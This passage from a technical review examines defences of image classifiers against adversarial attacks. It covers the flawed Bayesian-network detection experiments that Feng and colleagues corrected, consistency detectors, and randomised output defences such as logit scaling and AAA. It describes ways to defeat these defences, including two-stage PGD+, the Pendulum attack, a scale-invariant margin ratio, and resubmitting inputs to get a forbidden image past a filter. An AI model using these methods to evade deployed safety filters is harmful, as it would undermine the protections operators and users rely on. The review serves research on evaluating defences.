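Feng and colleagues do not dispute this theory for infinitely wide networks. They examined the public code behind four papers that claimed Bayesian networks can resist attacks or detect them, including Smith and Gal's paper, the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues and its 2020 forerunner. The code for all four contained the same mistake, a double softmax. Standard attack software takes logits and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network returns probabilities, because it has to average after the softmax. Applying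 the softmax again flattens these probabilities, which weakens the attack. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes 23%.

The code for the two related papers also averaged the gradients of the loss instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Some logits were so large that the gradients vanished numerically. The fourth paper, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), proposed a training penalty for Bayesian networks. Its attack computed the gradient from a single random draw and used a step tens of thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit. The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST digits before and after Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method that would draw from the exact posterior if run long enough.

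| Network | FGSM, original | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, ε = 0.3 | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, ε = 0.3 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |
| Training penalty, ε = 0.16 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Training penalty, ε = 0.3 | 25.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The original HMC figures already showed a sign of gradient masking, because accuracy was slightly higher under the iterative attack than under the one-step attack. The correction changes the results less for the network with the training penalty, because that network was never very robust to PGD.

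Smith and Gal's detection experiment had two further problems. They ran the clean, noisy and attacked images through the network separately, with its normalisation layers still in training mode. In that mode, the layers rescale each image using statistics from its batch, which can reveal whether it is clean, noisy or attacked. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels ran from 0 to 255. This removed most of the picture and made the noisy images look alike, so the random passes hardly disagreed about them.

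The clipping error could explain all of the favourable result. The detector had to rank ordinary inputs, including the noisy images, below attacked ones. If the noisy images made up half of the ordinary inputs and always scored lower than the attacked images, they would contribute 0.5 to the AUROC. An overall AUROC of 0.728 would then leave 0.228 for the clean half, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.46 between attacked and clean images, slightly worse than guessing. This calculation assumes the mixture, but it agrees with Feng and colleagues' results after they corrected the code. Detection was then no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

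They then built a stronger attack on the cats-and-dogs network. It first targeted the network with dropout switched off, then took 40 more steps to reduce the uncertainty of the dropout version. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed. As with SAP, the base network's gradients were useful for attacking the randomised version.

### Four inference methods under a two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so that their conclusion would not rest only on other people's code. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two other forms of variational inference. One gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, and the other, a recent method with strong results on unattacked data, uses distributions over functions. HMC was too slow for large networks, so they ran it only on a network of about 100,000 weights, and not on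 CIFAR-10.

PGD used 40 steps with 10 draws of the weights per step, and each prediction averaged 100 draws. A two-stage version, PGD+, used 40 steps to change the label, then 40 more to lower the total entropy while staying within the perturbation limit.

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the highest total entropy. They measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives an average of about 50% if the attack always succeeds. The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible averages, but these figures treat the accuracy curves as straight lines. A perfect detector's accuracy is exactly 0.5/(1 − r) until the rejection rate r reaches one half, which makes the limits about 85% and 15%.

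| | MNIST: accuracy under PGD | MNIST: selective accuracy, FGSM | MNIST: selective accuracy, PGD+ | CIFAR-10: accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10: selective accuracy, FGSM | CIFAR-10: selective accuracy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 86.7% | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 83.3% | 27.3% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 19.7% |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.6% | 75.0% | 20.3% | 5.3% | 82.4% | 19.9% |
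| Distributions over functions | 0.6% | 88.5% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 85.2% | 20.1% |

Under PGD, an iterative attack, the Bayesian networks were about as inaccurate as ordinary networks, whose accuracy was 1.1% on MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10. Detection appeared excellent under FGSM, a one-step attack, but dropped sharply under PGD. This explains how early studies that used one-step attacks could reach favourable conclusions.

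Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was nearly as damaging as PGD+ on CIFAR-10. It left Monte Carlo dropout with a selective accuracy of 22.9%. A value so far below 50% means the network was generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. The actual ECE was probably far higher than 0.058, the lower bound from accuracy alone, because an averaged prediction with low entropy puts most of its probability on one class, and that class was wrong 96% of the time. Feng and colleagues did not measure ECE, but they did report the average negative log-likelihood of the accepted images, which rose from 0.04 on clean data to 10.6 under PGD. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00002 for the true class.

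HMC on MNIST is an exception. Its selective accuracy stayed at 60.2% under PGD+, so its uncertainty still ranked attacked images somewhat better than chance. On FashionMNIST it fell to 41.3%, while the other methods scored between 24% and 29%. As Smith and Gal had hoped, a better approximation to the posterior seems to make uncertainty a better warning of attack, but not a reliable one. It is not yet known how larger HMC networks behave. These tests used only total entropy, so the direct evidence against mutual information comes from the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment.

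### Attacks that get ordinary inputs rejected

Feng and colleagues tried another attack on the same detector, in a setting where Bayesian networks usually do well. They mixed ordinary test images with an equal number from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Every answer on the unrelated images counts as wrong, so the system should reject them first. The attacker changed only the unrelated images, to lower the entropy of the network's predictions on them.

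With Monte Carlo dropout, selective accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 15.3%. This is about as low as it can go, meaning the system rejected almost all the ordinary images before the unrelated ones. On MNIST, selective accuracy fell from 83.9% to 20.0% with dropout and from 83.9% to 47.2% with HMC.

The system rejected the ordinary images because it had to reject a fixed share of inputs, as it would if a human reviewer could handle only a set number of cases. With a fixed entropy threshold, the attack would not have affected the ordinary images, but it would have let the unrelated images through with confident labels. In either case, the user receives confident labels for images that belong to none of the network's classes.

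### When extra passes add information beyond confidence

Such failures raise the more general question of whether extra passes can reveal anything about correctness that the base network's output does not. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* examines this question using passes on slightly altered images instead of dropout passes. Its score combines how often the label stays the same under six mild changes (a two-degree rotation, brighter pixels, higher contrast, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression) with how little the confidence moves.

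Let z be the logits for the unaltered image and Δ the change in the logits caused by one alteration. To flip a label with margin m, the top logit and a rival must close a gap of m between them. The shortest way is for each to move by m/2, so a flip requires

$$m\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The margin is already part of z. Consistency can therefore add information only if Δ differs between right and wrong predictions that have the same z. If it doesn't, then

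$$P(\text{correct}\mid z,\text{consistency})=P(\text{correct}\mid z),$$

and no score that includes consistency can rank errors better than the best score based on z alone. The proof uses nothing specific to image alterations, so the same condition applies to dropout, with Δ as the difference between a random pass and the base network.

On clean images, the consistency score was redundant with ordinary confidence. For 16 networks with fixed features and a newly trained final layer, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.876, while the consistency score reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among images with similar margins, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

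Consistency did help when confidence was distorted. On images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11, and the benefit was largest where the networks were most over-confident. But a system has to learn how to combine the two signals, and when it had no noisy images to learn from, adding consistency gained almost nothing. An operator facing a new type of attack would similarly have no examples to learn from.

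The paper then tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks against a PGD attack that ignored the detector. The table shows the AUROC for separating attacked from clean images.

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency under all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency under Gaussian noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |

At ε = 8/255, attacked images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones, but the full consistency score still detected many of them. The noise-only score, which is closest to the random defences, failed badly because predictions on strongly attacked images were more stable under slight noise than predictions on clean images. The full score therefore relied on the other changes to detect attacks. Blur and similar smoothing need no randomness. They partly undo the attacker's perturbation, which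 may be why they help detect it.

The paper also reports one adaptive attack, on four of the networks, which maximised the classification loss minus a penalty for instability under the six changes. At ε = 8/255 without the penalty, the attack changed every label, and the detector's AUROC was 0.76. With a moderate penalty, it changed 86% of labels and the AUROC fell to 0.67. With a heavy penalty, it changed only 9% and the AUROC fell to 0.05. The paper interprets this as a trade-off: an attacker can fool the network or keep the prediction stable, but can rarely do both. Most images in the heavy-penalty test kept their original labels, so the AUROC of 0.05 does not show that successful attacks escape detection.

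The trade-off may also reflect the form of the attack, which pursued both goals at once through a weighted sum. The paper partly concedes this by making no claim of robustness. Feng and colleagues tried a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty against Bayesian networks and found it weaker than PGD+, which changes the label first and then removes the uncertainty. The paper on the consistency detector did not test it against a two-stage attack of that kind.

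## Noise in the scores returned to users

A black-box attacker who sees an online service's scores can change an image slightly, check whether the score of the true class has fallen, and repeat until the label changes. Some defences therefore make the returned scores unreliable. Ordinary users receive the same scores, so these defences can mislead them too.

### Searching by watching the scores

Most of these attacks follow the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Some attacks estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. If f(x) is the margin, u a random direction and μ a small step, each pair gives

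$$g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u,$$

and the attacker averages g over several directions. Other attacks search at random and keep a change only if it lowers the margin. The Square attack, which alters square patches at random positions, works this way. Against an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that it succeeded every time, after an average of 115 queries, with ε = 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

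Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that a service returning only labels would deprive users of the confidence scores they need to know when the model is likely to be wrong. They add that attacks using labels alone need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores.

Noise in the scores makes it hard to tell which of two images has the lower margin. Suppose a useful change lowers the margin by 0.01, and each answer carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one answer for each image then identifies the image with the lower margin only 53% of the time. If the attacker averages 100 answers for each image, this rises to 76%, and with 1,000 answers it reaches 99%. The attack therefore remains possible but requires more queries.

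### Noise in the input, the features and the outputs

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise of size ν to the input, drawn afresh for each query. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that such noise breaks these attacks' assumption that the output corresponds exactly to the submitted input. According to Qin and colleagues, the protection depends on how large ν is relative to the attacker's step size μ. An attacker can take larger steps to reduce the effect of the noise, but larger steps give poorer gradient estimates. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%. More noise lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which limits how much the defender can add.

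*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds the noise inside the network, to intermediate features, which again lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add it to the logits, but only when confidence is low, because attackers often search with images close to the boundary between two classes. For ImageNet, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 whenever confidence was below 0.3.

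An earlier proposal adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities themselves. If the top class leads a rival by δ and each probability gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the rival overtakes it with probability Φ(−δ/(σ√2)). For a lead of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, this is 8%. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so it understates this probability when the noise is small. The noisy scores also need not form a probability distribution. The top score could be 1.05, for example, which has no meaning as a confidence.

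### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, avoids changing the label by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query from a uniform distribution between a and b. The ratio of any two class probabilities then becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}.$$

A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for any positive m, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. This is temperature scaling with a random temperature T = 1/m, so values of m above 1 raise confidence.

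The ranges tested in the paper mostly raise confidence, because most draws of the logit multiplier are above 1. About 95% are above 1 with a range of 0.5 to 10, and more than 99.9% with a range of 0.5 to 1000. If one of two classes leads by 1 logit, the base network's confidence is 0.73, but the average confidence over draws is 0.95 for the narrower range and 0.9995 for the wider one. A user who averaged repeated answers would therefore not recover the original 0.73.

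The scaling interferes with random search because a small m makes the margin look small. The attacker then keeps that image as the best so far, and later images that are actually closer to the boundary look worse if their m is larger. With the wider range, successful Square attacks averaged 92 queries out of a possible 10,000, which suggests that the search usually either succeeded early or got stuck.

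An attacker may be able to get around the defence because it multiplies every logit by the same factor. Logits of 4, 3 and 1 have a lead of 1 (4 − 3) and a spread of 3 (4 − 1). Multiplying them all by m changes both numbers, but the lead divided by the spread is still 1/3. This ratio contains no randomness and reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so an attacker could follow it instead of the margin. The attack would need only the scaled logits and knowledge of how the defence works, and the paper assumes the attacker has both. The paper's own adaptive attack only averages repeated answers, so the success rates below may understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

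### Attack success and clean calibration

The paper compares the defences on a ResNet-18 with 95.53% clean accuracy. ECE is averaged over five runs on all 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, with 100 bins. The last column is the success rate of the Square attack on 1,000 images, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Clean ECE | Square attack success |
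|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0268 | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | −0.8 | 0.0302 | 89.8% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | −3.4 | 0.0454 | 79.0% |
| Feature noise | −0.6 | 0.0267 | 70.9% |
| Logit noise | −0.4 | 0.0263 | 66.2% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5–10 | 0 | 0.0401 | 59.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5–1000 | 0 | 0.0448 | 43.1% |

Logit scaling gave the best protection, but it raised clean ECE by half with the narrower range and by two thirds with the wider one. Feature and logit noise left ECE almost unchanged. The attack results depend somewhat on the images. When the experimenters attacked all 10,000 test images, success against logit scaling rose to 69.3% and 53.0%, more than the random selection of 1,000 images alone could explain.

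In a separate test on 2,000 images, the attacker took up to 1,000 steps and averaged several answers at each step, a form of expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Defence | 1 answer per step | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
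| Logit scaling, 0.5–10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5–1000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging answers helped the attacker against every defence, though the attacker also used up to ten times as many queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* found that averaging could help even when the total number of queries stayed the same. When the attacker averaged 100 answers per step, on a different set of images, the attack succeeded 73% to 74% of the time against logit scaling and about 84% against the other defences.

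### What a clean ECE of 0.0448 means

The undefended network misclassifies 4.47% of the clean images, and logit scaling doesn't change any labels. If the scaled network gave every image a confidence of 1, all the predictions would fall in the top bin with an accuracy of 0.9553, and ECE would be 1 − 0.9553 = 0.0447. The measured ECE for the wider range is 0.0448, and it varied by only 0.0001 over the five runs.

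An ECE of this size could arise in other ways, but multiplying the logits by about 500 on average pushes the confidence close to 1 on almost every image, so it no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who defers predictions with confidence below 0.9 would defer almost nothing and accept nearly all of the errors.

The stronger input noise has almost the same ECE as logit scaling, but most of its increase in ECE seems to come from lower accuracy, while the increase under logit scaling comes entirely from higher confidence. The noise lowers accuracy to about 92.1%. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so mean confidence was at most 0.966.

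*Random Logit Scaling* also measures how far each defence moves the vector of probabilities. The average distance is smaller for logit scaling (0.022 for the narrower range and 0.027 for the wider one) than for feature noise (0.028). But the base network is already close to certain on most images, so pushing its confidence up to 1 hardly moves the vector. The few images with lower confidence contribute little to the average, although a warning would be most useful on those images.

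All of these ECE figures are for clean images. The paper doesn't report confidence under attack, so the following estimates assume that it stays near 1. ECE would then be close to 1 on successfully attacked images, where accuracy is zero. Over the whole test set, including the images that survived the attack, ECE would be about the overall error rate. That is about 0.46, since 4.47% of images were misclassified before the attack and 43.1% of the rest were fooled by it.

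They also depend on how far the attack pushes an image past the boundary. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the wrong class with a tiny lead. The next table gives the average confidence for several leads, calculated for two classes.

| Lead of the wrong class (logits) | Base network | Scaling, 0.5–10 | Scaling, 0.5–1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.62 |
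| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.63 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |

With the wider range, only leads of a few thousandths of a logit would keep confidence well below 1. The base network would report close to 0.5 for the first three rows, which would warn a careful user that the answer was doubtful. Scaling removes most of that warning from the second row on. An attacker can also increase the lead by continuing the attack after the label changes.

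### Shaping the scores without randomness

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence by Chen and colleagues, alters the logits by a fixed rule, so the same image always gets the same scores. The rule divides the possible margins into intervals, usually 6 logits wide, and reverses the direction of change within each one. In the linear version, a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin therefore sees the reported margin rise and abandons that search direction.

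The defence also tries to return calibrated confidence. It adjusts the logits z to minimise

$$|\text{margin}(z)-\text{misleading margin}|+\beta\,|\text{confidence}(z)-\text{calibrated confidence}|,$$

where the calibrated confidence comes from temperature scaling fitted on separate images. The two aims can conflict. A margin of 1 between the top two classes limits confidence to 0.73, even if the calibrated value is 0.95, and the weight β determines the compromise.

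On clean CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet had an ECE of 0.0352 undefended, 0.0246 with linear AAA and 0.0632 with input noise. AAA also lowered ECE on two ImageNet networks, from 0.054 to 0.043 and from 0.084 to 0.074. *Random Logit Scaling* reports a similar result, with an ECE of 0.0220 for a sine-shaped version of AAA and 0.0268 without a defence. But AAA includes temperature scaling and these undefended networks don't, so the improvement may come from that step alone. The proper control would be temperature scaling without the misleading margins.

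The fixed rule is also easier to exploit. If an attacker knows that the linear version reverses the margin, they can look for changes that raise the returned margin. Chen and colleagues designed the sine version to resist this by making the returned margin alternately rise and fall. In their tests, it kept 76.4% accuracy when the attacker searched in the opposite direction, compared with 78.3% under the ordinary attack. These attacks used only 100 queries.

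The Pendulum attack, introduced in the logit scaling paper, alternately lowers and raises the returned margin, reversing direction whenever it stops making progress. With up to 10,000 queries, it increased the Square attack's success against sine AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks took an average of nearly 3,000 queries, so a test with 100 could not have revealed the weakness. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found the same weakness on ImageNet. For one network, reversing direction cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with sine AAA, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version.

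Fu and colleagues replace the smooth curve with one that jumps between two branches, so neither direction of search is reliable. They tested choosing the branch at random and choosing it by a fixed rule. On that network, worst-case accuracy was 66.6% with the random choice and 66.3% with the fixed rule, so randomness made little difference. The defence can also distort confidence near the boundary. With their settings, a true lead close to zero is returned as a lead of about 1.8, which raises a two-class confidence from 0.50 to 0.86. An adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary would get the same increase.

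*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a deterministic defence, on the grounds that attackers can average out randomness. The defence selects the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate points away from the true one. It keeps the predicted label and limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities to a chosen ξ. Since the probabilities still sum to one, the top probability and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can each change by at most ξ/2. Logit scaling does not set such a limit in advance.

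### Submitting the same input again

Randomness can also help an attacker who does no searching. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer, for example to get a forbidden image past a filter once. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N answers are right with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is 37%. Repeating an input doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

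Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts by an attacker affect the accuracy of randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to several copies of an input and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, then divided the results into groups of n to simulate repeated predictions. A deterministic version, which used the same noise for every prediction, had constant accuracy however many attempts the attacker made. The random version's accuracy fell as attempts increased, even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original defence.

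The same selection undermines calibration. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and each fresh draw is right with probability 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated over single draws. The chance of at least one confident wrong answer in N independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.1)^N,$$

which is 0.88 for N = 20. If the attacker submits each input up to 20 times and keeps the first wrong answer, only 12% of the final answers are right, although all of them still have a confidence of 0.9. Their ECE is 0.78. The original calibration was correct for a draw chosen at random, but the attacker chose the draw after seeing the answer.

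Logit scaling prevents this attack from changing the label, because every draw ranks the classes in the same order. The attacker can still select a confidence by repeating the query. Suppose an adversarial image gives the wrong class a lead of 0.5 logits, which corresponds to a two-class confidence of 0.62 in the base network. With a scaling factor between 0.5 and 10, a single draw raises the confidence above 0.95 with probability 0.43, and five draws do so at least once with probability 0.94.

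### Averaging the draws or fixing them

A service can reduce the problem by averaging several passes before it answers. Suppose that, with two classes, each pass is wrong with probability 0.1 and always has a confidence of 0.9. An average of 11 passes gives the wrong label only if at least six are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting at least one wrong label in 20 submissions is then 0.6%, compared with 88% for single passes.

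Averaging helps much less if the attacker finds an input on which 45% of passes are wrong. Even with 101 passes per answer, about 16% of averaged answers have the wrong label, and submitting the input twenty times produces at least one wrong label 97% of the time. Most of these wrong answers have a confidence only slightly above 0.5, because the passes are almost evenly split. Users are therefore still protected if they accept only confident answers, but not if they act on every label. If an attack makes most passes wrong, an averaged answer is wrong more often than a single pass.

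Fixing the random draw stops an attacker from getting a new answer by resubmitting an identical input. The service has to use the same draw for all inputs, because if it derived the draw from the image, the attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel. Fixing the draw does not calibrate the classifier, so an input that gets a confident wrong answer will get it every time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested how much accuracy defences lose under white-box attack when their randomness is fixed. For smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally accurate with five or more noisy copies. A defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model lost more. Its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed draw and 83% when it alternated between two. With three draws in rotation, it matched the fully random version. Rotating three draws also limits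 selection, because resubmitting an image can produce at most three different answers. In the example with a 10% chance of a confident wrong answer per draw, an attacker would succeed at most 27% of the time.

An attacker who learns the fixed draws can optimise against them. Both fixing the noise and averaging the scores weaken the original defence against attackers who search with scores. Fixed draws return identical scores for identical images, and averaging, which gives users steadier confidence scores, removes much of the noise that misleads the search. Qin and colleagues make this objection to majority voting, which they say can help attackers estimate the gradient, so their own defence uses a single noisy pass per query.
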